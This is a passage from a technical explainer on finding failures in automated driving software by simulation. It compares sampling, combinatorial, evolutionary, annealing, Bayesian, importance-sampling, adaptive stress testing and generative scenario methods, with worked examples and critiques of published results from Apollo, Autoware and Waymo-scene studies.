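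Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs are also independent, so they can run in parallel on many computers. A variant called Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into equal intervals and draws from every interval, which prevents accidental gaps when there are few runs.

Random runs may find no failures in a reliable system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in and random errors distorted its perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs over 26 hours, while a simple driver model from the academic literature crashed in 40.1% of runs. By the rule above, the truck's 2,000 runs show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails in less than 0.15% of such runs. Two guided methods found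 collisions that the random runs had missed.

### Covering every pair

Many parameters have only a few possible values, but ten parameters with four values each still give $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about a year to simulate at 30 seconds per run. Combinatorial testing runs only enough tests to include every combination of values for any $t$ parameters at least once. This set of tests is called a covering array. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites empirical studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures.

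For $t = 2$, ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 in total. One test contains 45 of them, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests. The minimum for ten factors is higher. If 16 tests covered all 720 combinations, each combination would occur exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each of the first test's ten values would have to occur in three other tests, which would take 30 other tests, but there are only 15. Finding the smallest possible set is computationally hard, so programs usually produce a somewhat larger one.

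Even 30 tests contain at most 30 of the 64 value combinations of any three factors. If the ADS fails only when low sun, a wet road and a parked van coincide, a set that covers every pair can easily miss the failure. Combinatorial testing also requires discrete values, so a test might specify "glare of one to two seconds" rather than an exact duration. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to draw random values within each interval. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* instead uses the covering array for the discrete factors and a guided search for the continuous ones.

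In *ComOpT*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) applied combinatorial testing to Apollo 6, a version of Baidu's open-source ADS. They turned each abstract combination into several concrete scenarios by picking a suitable piece of map and parameter values at random. They found, among other problems, that Apollo sometimes failed to make a simple right turn.

### Choosing the next test from the results

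A guided search uses the results so far to choose what to run next. Evolutionary search, also known as a genetic algorithm, works with a whole population of scenarios. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use a typical version:

1. Draw an initial population, for example 20 scenarios, by Latin hypercube sampling, and simulate each one.
2. Select parents, with a preference for the more dangerous scenarios.
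3. Combine the parameters of two parents, and occasionally change a value slightly at random.
4. Simulate the offspring, keep the best scenarios as the next population, and repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose one parent is the closing-car example with 1.2 seconds of glare, in which the ego vehicle stops closing with 6.4 m to spare. In the other parent, the ego vehicle drives at 18 m/s towards a car 35 m ahead that is moving at 4 m/s, and 1.5 seconds of glare leaves 1.75 m to spare. Neither parent ends in a crash, but an offspring that combines the first parent's starting distance and glare with the second parent's speeds does, because the ego vehicle would need about 9 m more road to avoid it.

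Evolutionary search can be used without knowing how the ADS works, and it can vary continuous and discrete parameters together. *Dynasto* (2026) uses it for these reasons to search over starting conditions such as speeds and lanes. Evolutionary search often finds more failures than random sampling. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), it produced twice as many collisions between Apollo and a pedestrian as random sampling did with the same search budget.

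A search can find more failures and still cover less of the failing region. On the valet parking system, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati compared random sampling with NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, giving each 2,000 runs. In one comparison, NSGA-II found 429 failures crowded together, while random sampling found 89 spread over most of the failing region. To measure coverage, the researchers averaged the distance from each failing point on their grid to the nearest failure the search had found. Over ten repetitions, this distance was 0.231 for NSGA-II and 0.073 for random sampling. Rewarding NSGA-II for unfamiliar scenarios reduced its distance to 0.153, still about twice that of random sampling.

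They attribute this to how NSGA-II selects scenarios. It optimized two objectives, a small distance to the pedestrian and a high speed at that moment, and it ranks highest the scenarios that no other scenario beats on both. These lie along a curve on which a smaller distance comes with a lower speed. The failures fill an area, so the algorithm converges on the curve and leaves much of that area unexplored. The advantage of random sampling shrank as failures became rarer. Under the strictest definition of failure, which only 0.4% of the grid met, the difference from NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. NSGA-II was better on average at finding individual failures.

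Many failures may also share a few causes. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests on Apollo with a genetic algorithm in *SafePlanner* and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 causes. One cause, failed turns at intersections, accounted for 88 of them. Only two were collisions with a stopped vehicle ahead, so a developer who worked through the causes by frequency would have reached this fault last. In the case they analysed, Apollo detected the vehicle reliably only from about 20 m, and a step that smooths the ride then prevented full braking.

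Simulated annealing follows a single scenario instead of a population. It changes the scenario slightly, runs the new version, and keeps it if it is more dangerous. If the new version is safer by $\Delta$, the search still keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and falls. If $\Delta$ is half a second of TTC, the probability is 61% at $T = 1$ and 0.7% at $T = 0.1$. Accepting safer versions early on lets the search leave a local optimum, a scenario that is more dangerous than its neighbours but not the most dangerous overall. The method is easy to set up, but each run depends on the one before, so extra computers help less.

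### Predicting the simulation

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations so slow that a developer can afford only a few hundred runs. It fits a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of the simulation, to the runs so far. For any untested scenario $x$, the surrogate gives a predicted fitness $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. If a low fitness means danger, a common rule is to run the scenario with the smallest value of

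$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ favours unexplored regions. Suppose the surrogate predicts a smallest gap of 3 m for one scenario, with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, and 5 m for another, with an uncertainty of 3 m. With $\kappa = 2$, the values are 2 and −1, so the second scenario runs next even though its predicted gap is larger. The result then improves the surrogate.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) distinguishes using a surrogate to choose the next simulation from using its predictions in place of simulation results. The second use is riskier. In one of the methods that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested, the program skips the simulation whenever the surrogate clearly predicts a pass or a failure. Across three scenarios, this method found an average of 96 confirmed failures per search,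 compared with 74 when every test ran in a detailed simulator. But in the two scenarios with Autoware Mini, an open-source ADS, it found only 11% and 17% of the kinds of failure that all the methods together found, while full simulation found 60% and 83%.

*SimFusion* instead predicts only whether a fast, simplified simulator would give the same verdict as the detailed one, and uses the fast one when it would. This found 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone and covered 94% and 100% of the kinds of failure in the same two scenarios.

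| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two or three parameters, fast simulation | Size multiplies with each parameter |
| Random sampling | Mapping failures that aren't very rare | Finds little in a reliable system |
| Combinatorial testing | Many factors with few values each | Misses failures that need more factors than it combines |
| Evolutionary search | Mixed parameters and thousands of runs | Finds many similar failures |
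| Simulated annealing | Many local optima, one computer | Runs must follow one another |
| Bayesian optimisation | Few continuous parameters, slow simulation | Predicts badly where small changes alter the outcome |

### A search for Apollo's rear-end crashes

Zhou's *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) combines crash data with a guided search. It starts from 143 crashes between two passenger cars, recorded on video in China from 2017 to 2023. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, so the ego vehicle, driven by Apollo 7.0, follows another car. Zhou reconstructed the crashes, removed outlying values and obtained four ranges:

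| Parameter | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 9 to 16.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Speed of the car ahead | 5.5 to 15.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Gap | 13.5 to 32.5 m | 1 m |
| Deceleration of the car ahead | 0.05 to 1.85 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |

The resulting grid has 60,480 concrete scenarios. Without the glare, the closing-car example almost matches one of them. A scenario's fitness is the lowest generalised time-to-collision (TTC) during the run. A value of zero is classed as a crash, up to 0.5 seconds as a near-crash, up to 1 second as high-risk and up to 2 seconds as risk. All four classes count as safety-critical.

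The algorithm extends simulated annealing. It first raises or lowers one of the four parameters by a random amount. After repeated rejections, it adapts the size of this change to the danger. Near a crash, the change is at most 10% of the parameter's range, so that the algorithm explores similar scenarios. In safe scenarios, it can be up to 80%. The algorithm then looks for the nearest untested scenarios on the grid, runs one of them, and accepts or rejects the result by the annealing rule. It gives more weight to changes that led to danger, so it picks them more often.

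Zhou compared the algorithm with a version that does not search for untested neighbours, a genetic algorithm and random sampling. The stated budget was 11,000 tests. The first four rows show the percentage of scenarios in each class that each method found.

| | New algorithm | Without neighbour search | Genetic algorithm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 96.83 | 78.09 | 77.25 | 25.05 |
| Near-crash | 92.07 | 77.37 | 82.81 | 25.75 |
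| High-risk | 84.38 | 70.54 | 73.71 | 23.75 |
| Risk | 71.65 | 60.49 | 74.30 | 25.10 |
| Share of tests that were safety-critical | 84.00 | 51.25 | 56.93 | 18.67 |

The abstract gives the coverage of safety-critical scenarios as 84.00%, but the detailed results show that this figure is the share of the algorithm's tests that were safety-critical. The coverage works out at about 82.5%. The test budgets don't quite match either. A random sample of 11,000 from the 60,480 scenarios would cover about 18% of any class, not the reported 25%, and the figures for all three rival methods fit about 15,000 tests. If the rivals did have more tests, the comparison understates the new algorithm's advantage. The new algorithm found all but about 80 of some 2,600 crash scenarios with less than a fifth of the runs needed for the full grid.

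This is a strong result, but only for a small space. The scenario covers only a straight six-lane road in the daytime, in clear, dry weather, with no traffic lights and nothing blocking the view. Zhou intended to choose the most common value of each feature, although four-lane roads were more common than wider ones. Common features can still be rare in combination. If the seven features were independent, only about five of the 143 crashes would have had them all.

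The ranges also leave out hard cases. The car ahead never brakes at an average of more than 1.85 m/s², so the search could not test an emergency stop. A coverage of 96.83% means that the algorithm found nearly all the crashes on this grid, which did not include cut-ins, pedestrians or low sun.

### How often the failures occur

Apollo crashed in about 4.3% of the scenarios on Zhou's grid. This would be its crash probability in such encounters only if every combination of speeds, gap and braking were equally common on the road. The truck in Warner and colleagues' study crashed in 94.6% of runs under one guided method, but the rate was that high because the method had learned which errors in perceived position cause a collision. Estimating the real probability requires the distribution of the parameters in traffic, $p(x)$. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of this kind of search, and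 only nine used realistic distributions.

The direct approach is to draw $n$ scenarios from $p(x)$ and count the failures. If the true probability is $P$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$. Dividing by $P$ gives the relative error $\varepsilon$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1-P}{P\,\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{1}{10^{-5} \times 0.1^2} = 10^7$$

for an event of probability 1 in 100,000 and a relative error of 10%. Ten million runs of 30 seconds would take one computer nine and a half years.

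Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution, $q(x)$, that produces failures more often, and then correcting for it. With $\mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

$$P = \int \mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The second integral is an average over $q$, so engineers can estimate it from $n$ runs drawn from $q$:

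$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The estimate weights each failure by $p/q$. Suppose the speeds and gap in the closing-car example are fixed, and the length of the glare follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.174 seconds. The ADS fails when the glare lasts at least two seconds, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. If the engineer instead draws the glare's length from an exponential distribution with a mean of two seconds, 37% of the runs fail. A failure at exactly two seconds has a weight of 0.0003, and failures with longer glare have even smaller weights. The engineer then needs about 1,500 runs for a 10% relative error, compared with ten million when drawing from the original distribution.

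The method works only if $q$ gives some probability to every scenario that fails, a condition stated in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). Suppose the ADS also fails in short glare when the gap is very small, but the engineer never samples small gaps. The estimate then converges to a value that is too low, and the engineer can't detect the mistake from the output because the calculated error still shrinks as usual. Drawing a tenth of the runs from $p$ satisfies the condition, but those runs would reveal an undiscovered kind of failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 only once per million total runs on average. Engineers therefore have to find the failing regions before they can estimate the probability of failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common methods for finding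 individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failing set.

### Recognising a poor search

A search stuck in a local optimum keeps finding similar failures, so the failure count rises while the number of distinct causes stays the same. A search from another starting point ends in a different part of the parameter range. Warner and colleagues saw this problem in the method with the 94.6% crash rate, which tended to repeat a single pattern. Their other guided method caused a collision in only 3.1% of its runs, but the collisions were more varied and required errors that were less improbable. These collisions are more useful to a developer who wants to know what can go wrong. Restarts and a comparison with random sampling can detect the problem with little effort.

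If the parameter ranges are too narrow, failures cluster at an edge. In the closing-car example with glare limited to two seconds, the only failure is at exactly two seconds, which suggests that there are more beyond that limit. If the ranges are too wide, the search returns many crashes that no vehicle could avoid, such as approaching a stationary car at 20 m/s from 10 m away. These have the worst fitness, so a guided search favours them unless the engineer filters them out with a model driver. The results give no sign, however, of a missing parameter, such as the ladder sticking out behind a car.

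According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), testers generally choose the parameters themselves instead of deriving them from crash records. This choice affects the overall mix of failures. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared a public set of 1,050 simulated Apollo collisions with collisions that companies testing automated vehicles had reported in California. The two sets differed significantly in weather, lighting, road conditions and collision types. A developer therefore can't use such a simulated set to conclude, for example, that rain causes a certain share of real crashes.

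Searching too many parameters makes the results unstable. A motorway lane-change scenario in *SimFusion* has ten search parameters. The detailed simulator completed an average of 70 runs in six hours, but testing every combination of the parameters' highest and lowest values would take 1,024. Six repetitions of the same search each found between 9 and 26 failures.

In importance sampling, the weights of independent parameters multiply, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. The runs carry about as much information as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted runs, where $w_i$ is the ratio $p/q$ for run $i$. If the average squared weight is 1.5 for each of 20 parameters, the average squared weight of a whole run is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, and 10,000 runs carry about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

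Engineers can shrink the search by holding constant the parameters that seem to have little effect, but they may miss one that matters only in combination with another. Holding parameters constant doesn't help much when the car ahead may change its acceleration at any moment. Ten changes a second over ten seconds would add 100 parameters, and the value of each that is most likely to cause a failure depends on what the ADS has just done.

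## Searching over how other road users behave

Fixed parameters cannot describe a road user who reacts. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb and the ADS slows down as a precaution. The pedestrian takes this as an invitation to cross and steps out just as the ADS, having detected no movement, speeds up again. A concrete scenario can reproduce this misunderstanding only by fixing when the pedestrian steps out, say 3 seconds after the start. If the next software version slows down half a second earlier, the ego vehicle will be somewhere else after 3 seconds and the test will no longer reproduce the misunderstanding. A rule such as "step out once the car has slowed to 5 m/s" would still reproduce it.

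Such a rule, called a policy, picks a road user's next action from the current situation. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts policies with generators that set the starting conditions or whole paths in advance. Paths are easier to control and take less computing, while policies are more flexible but require a far larger search. With 33 possible actions at each of 100 time steps, there are $33^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{152}$.

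Researchers treat this search as a sequential decision problem called a Markov decision process. At each time step, the search program reads the state, such as the position and speed of each road user, and picks an action for the road users other than the ego vehicle. The simulator then moves all of them forward, including the ego vehicle, and returns a new state and a reward. In reinforcement learning, the program improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The program controls the other road users, and the ADS is part of its environment.

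### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrates it on software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Lee argues that where failures can't be eliminated completely, as in traffic, developers need to know which are the most likely. If $E$ is the set of states in which a collision has happened, the problem is

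$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E.$$

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies AST to a car travelling at 11 m/s towards a pedestrian crossing. The state contains each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. At every step, the search picks six disturbances per pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the sensors' measurements of position and velocity. It can therefore combine difficult pedestrian behaviour with a sensor error. A normal distribution describes how likely the disturbances are, and on average the pedestrian keeps walking as before and the sensors make no error.

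The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision,} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out with no collision,} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian, and $M$ measures how many standard deviations the disturbance lies from the expected one. A run that ends 5 m apart scores about −15,000 and one that ends 1 m apart about −11,000, so early in the search the pedestrian learns to get close. A collision after 20 disturbances of one standard deviation each scores −14. A collision that needs only three disturbances of two standard deviations scores −3.3. Once the search finds collisions, it therefore looks for less far-fetched ones.

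In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommend a step reward proportional to the logarithm of the action's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure then has the highest total reward. The reward at the crossing only approximates this. One disturbance of three standard deviations carries a penalty of log 4, while three disturbances of one standard deviation carry a total penalty of log 8, so the single large disturbance gets the higher reward. Under the normal distribution, however, the three small ones are about 20 times as likely. The search therefore finds a fairly likely failure, but not necessarily the most likely one.

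Koren and colleagues solved the problem with Monte Carlo tree search and with deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of disturbances. It repeatedly follows a branch that has scored well or that it has rarely tried, finishes the run with random disturbances, and updates the scores along the branch. The disturbances determine everything random in the simulation, so replaying a sequence always leads to the same situation, and the search doesn't need to read the simulator's internal state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes that state as input and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. Training makes the disturbances that led to higher rewards more probable.

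| Start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

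Koren and colleagues report that deep learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but this holds only in the first and third cases, and the figure in the second is 43%. Their step counts for tree search are averages multiplied by 100, to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. In the second case, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, far fewer than deep learning. Deep learning still has a clear advantage in the two harder cases, and the collisions it found were more plausible in all three.

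Only the second case was useful to the developer. The pedestrian walked almost straight ahead, and the car hit them because its software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. The fix is to make the software also take account of pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. The driving software was a simple car-following rule that Koren and colleagues had adapted and did not consider safe.

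*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* points out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit for every other failure. It doesn't limit their combined likelihood, since a million failures that are each half as likely as that one are together 500,000 times as likely. The limit also depends on an accurate model of how people behave. The model at the crossing draws a new acceleration at every step, so a pedestrian who drifts sideways for 20 steps is penalized 20 times, although a real person might have made only one decision.

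An early version of the deep-learning solver had to begin again for every initial position and speed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, addressed this with a solver that uses the similarity between initial conditions. Lee also describes a differential version of AST, which searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to find what a software update has broken. It leaves out collisions that would happen with both versions, such as when someone walks into the side of a stationary car.

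### Twenty-five versions of one failure

Like the guided searches in the previous section, AST tends to return to a failure it has already found. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used a tree search to find 25 failures in a scenario where two cars approach a crossing with a pedestrian on either side. In all 25, the first car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car.

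They then added a reward for being different. The program divides each new path into segments, measures the average distance to the corresponding segments of earlier failures, and pays more for larger distances. With the same number of iterations, it again found 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
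| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

This is an improvement because two of the three types point to faults in the driving software, but 15 of the 25 were still the useless kind. Distance between paths is also an imperfect measure of variety. If a pedestrian walks the same path in two collisions, the program would count them as near-duplicates, even if glare caused one and a tracking error caused the other.

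In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues rewarded a collision only if the car had first broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This shifted the search towards collisions the car could be blamed for. They left combining the two rewards for later work.

Rapidly exploring random trees avoid much of the repetition because they aim to spread out. Roboticists developed them to plan paths around obstacles. In a scenario search, each node of the tree is a simulated situation, and the program adds nodes as follows:

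1. Pick a target situation at random, for example the ego vehicle 8 m from the crossing at 10 m/s with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane.
2. Find the existing node closest to it.
3. Restart the simulation from that node, try several actions for the pedestrian over a short time, and keep the one that ends closest to the target.
4. Add the result to the tree and repeat.

Most random targets fall in large unexplored regions, so the tree keeps growing into them. The method needs no reward for danger, although engineers can add one. They must define "closest" in a way that combines differences in metres with differences in metres per second. They must also be able to save and restore the whole simulation, including whatever the ADS has stored about the last few seconds, because the ADS may brake for a pedestrian it is tracking but not for one its tracking software has just lost, even if the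 two situations are otherwise identical. The basic method also ignores how likely the pedestrian's behaviour is, so a collision it finds may require the pedestrian to move in a very unlikely way.

### Training on the critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) aimed to estimate how often an ADS would crash in traffic, which neither AST nor a random tree does. They used simulated drivers who behave normally most of the time and dangerously at well-chosen moments.

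Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because crashes are rare. In one simulation, a vehicle driving 400 m in normal motorway traffic crashed about once in 6 million runs. Nearly all the training data therefore contains no information about crashes, and random variation obscures the little that does.

Dense reinforcement learning removes the time steps that are not critical from each run and joins the rest, so the reward at the end of the run passes directly from one critical step to the previous one. To find the critical steps, the program calculates a criticality measure for every step, which is a deliberately generous estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. In one example, a car cuts in and makes the ego vehicle brake. After 28 uncritical steps, or 2.8 seconds, a car behind uses the opening to change lanes, and they crash. With those 28 steps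 removed, training links the cut-in directly to the lane change.

Feng and colleagues first tested dense learning on a simpler problem, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 for every crash. Dense learning removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps from the training data. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

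To estimate a crash rate, they gave the network a narrower job. At each critical moment, it sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Otherwise, that vehicle and all the others follow a model of normal driving. This is importance sampling, applied to behaviour. If $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$, $P$ its probability in normal traffic and $q$ its probability in the test, each run has the weight

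$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Suppose a driver would make a certain cut-in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. A crash that follows the cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash, which is the ratio of the original probability to the raised one. If the driver stays in the lane instead, the ratio is about 1.11. At every step where the network doesn't intervene, it is exactly 1. A run of several hundred steps therefore has only a few factors that differ from 1, which avoids the collapse of the weights that occurs when many parameters change at once.

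The training reward is higher when crashes have smaller weights, because a few heavily weighted crashes would make the estimate unstable. Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed policy, because when the network trained on runs from its own changing policy, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

They compared the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

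| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source ADS Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and could react to them throughout. Nobody drove the 25 million comparison tests, so the largest speed-ups have not been checked directly. Feng and colleagues did check the 400 m simulation by running 234 million tests in normal traffic, and the crash rate agreed with the weighted estimate. At that rate, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so they could not have revealed an error much smaller than a third. The trained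 traffic produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million tests, and each counted on average as one twenty-thousandth of a crash in the weighted estimate.

The study was a large advance in estimating crash rates, but its estimate is only as accurate as its model of normal driving. It varied other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road but not the weather, so the estimated rate excludes crashes caused by glare.

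### Traffic models trained on recordings

AST describes a pedestrian with a handful of numbers. A generative model learns how people move from recorded traffic and can then propose new movements. Diffusion models are the best-known kind. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded paths, and a network learns to remove it. To generate a scenario, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until realistic paths remain.

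A guided diffusion model also pushes the paths towards a collision at each step. In simplified form,

$$\tau_{k-1} = \mu(\tau_k) - \lambda \nabla J(\tau_k) + \sigma_k z,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the set of paths at noise level $k$, $\mu(\tau_k)$ is the network's less noisy version, $J$ is a cost such as the distance between another car and the ego vehicle, and $\sigma_k z$ is a little fresh noise. With $\lambda = 0$, the result is ordinary traffic. As $\lambda$ grows, the other car heads for the ego vehicle more directly and behaves less like the drivers in the recordings. Two published systems, AdvDiffuser and DiffScene, use guided diffusion.

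The cost function requires a path for the ego vehicle. A real ADS supplies no gradient, so the program must usually use a predicted path or a simplified driver. The ADS may then behave differently in the test. Running the ADS after every attempt would help, but Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, consider diffusion too computationally demanding for repeated rounds with a planner that is still learning. They use a faster model that proposes 32 possible paths for one other car in a recorded scene, and a separate rule chooses among them.

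Language models can guide the choice of behaviour at a higher level, since they can work with descriptions such as "the van pulls out and the car behind blocks the escape". *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) reviews scenario generators that accept text, images, maps or sensor data. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues against having a language model write the paths directly, because this is slow and imprecise, and the paths may break the laws of physics.

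### Two recent generators

RCG uses examples of real crashes to guide its search. Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes and discarded those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash. Software extracted the approximate paths of 385 road users from the remaining 144 scenarios. They trained a network on a large set of everyday driving and then on these crashes, so that it learned to give similar behaviour similar representations.

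To create a test, RCG looks at up to five earlier runs of the ego vehicle in the same scene. From the 32 paths proposed for the other car, it keeps the six that come closest to where the ego vehicle drove and picks the one most like known unsafe behaviour. This rule replaces the scoring in two older generators, CAT and SEAL. In CAT, the other car follows the chosen path regardless of what happens, while in SEAL it uses the path as a goal and adjusts to the ego vehicle.

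In KG-ASG, a small language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, reads a description of the scene and picks a type of collision, one car to cause it, and up to two others to take away the ego vehicle's room to escape. A program then selects these cars' paths, again from 32 proposals per car. If the ego vehicle avoids the collision, the program uses the ego vehicle's path to adjust the timing and position, and tries again up to five times.

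Both studies used recorded scenes from Waymo's open dataset in the MetaDrive simulator. The table also includes SAGE, another generator from 2026. For RCG, a run failed if the ego vehicle crashed or left the road; for the other two, it failed if there was a collision or similar safety-critical event.

| Generator | Ego vehicle | Could it react during the run? | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCG with SEAL | Recorded path | No | 53% |
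| RCG with SEAL | Learned planner | Yes | 65% |
| KG-ASG | Recorded path | No | 92.6% |
| KG-ASG | Learned planner | Yes | 39.0% |
| KG-ASG | Car-following rule | Yes | 47.4%, or 55.4% with retries |
| SAGE | Recorded path | No | 76.2% |
| SAGE | Learned planner | Yes | 28.4% |

The 92.6% collision rate is the least informative figure because an ego vehicle on a recorded path doesn't brake or steer away. It mainly measures how well a program can make two paths cross. KG-ASG caused far fewer collisions against planners that could react, although retries raised the collision rate by 7 to 14 percentage points for three different controllers.

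The 65% for RCG is also misleading because the same planner, trained without adversaries, failed in 50% of ordinary, unmodified scenes. The dangerous driver therefore added only about 15 percentage points. Neither study tested a complete ADS with real sensor data.

The language model in KG-ASG didn't raise the number of collisions. A version without it had a success rate of 93.0%, but in 43.6% of its scenarios more than one car hit the ego vehicle, which makes the cause hard to identify. The full system had no such scenarios. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, probably account for much of this improvement. A version with the language model but without some of these rules produced a valid collision, caused by the intended car alone, in only 68.8% of scenarios, compared with 92.2% when the rules were included.

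### Danger, plausibility and weak planners

More dangerous scenarios tend to be less realistic. In the RCG study, planners completed 33.2% of SEAL's scenarios and 39.1% when RCG chose the path, so RCG's were easier. They were also closer to recorded driving. This is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. For acceleration, the distance fell from 0.160 with SEAL alone to 0.117 with RCG, compared with 0.032 for unmodified scenes. With CAT in place of SEAL, the scenarios became less dangerous by a similar amount, but the distance fell only from 0.291 to 0.281.

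These distances are comparable only within one study. SEAL scores 0.160 in the RCG paper and 1.544 in the KG-ASG paper, which took many of the figures for other methods from other publications. By the KG-ASG paper's own measures, KG-ASG matched recorded speeds much better than CAT, SEAL and SAGE, but matched recorded accelerations worse than all three. People brake and swerve harder when they are about to crash than they do in ordinary traffic, so a distance of zero isn't the goal.

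The two studies also differ on what counts as realistic. KG-ASG rejects paths that leave the road, cross lines or ignore signals. Stoler and colleagues don't penalise leaving the road because it often happens in real crashes. Both choices are defensible, but a developer who used only KG-ASG's scenarios would never test the ADS against a driver who runs a red light. KG-ASG's physical limits are looser than its traffic rules. Even with both in force, it reports violation rates of 13.0% for acceleration and 19.4% for sideways acceleration.

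If a search doesn't penalise improbable behaviour, it can produce crashes in which the other vehicles cooperate. When Feng and colleagues rewarded their network only for crashes, three vehicles worked together to surround the ego vehicle and cause one. Real drivers don't coordinate like this, but they might box in a car by accident. The simulated collision alone doesn't show how probable that is, so we can't tell from it whether a large fleet would encounter the situation once a year or once a century.

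An adversary trained against a weak planner learns to exploit whichever fault is easiest to reach. At the pedestrian crossing, the software did not respond to anyone beyond the kerb. Once the developer fixes that fault, the pedestrian trained against the old version may never cause another collision, even if the software has several other faults. A low failure rate against old adversaries is therefore weak evidence that a new version is safe.

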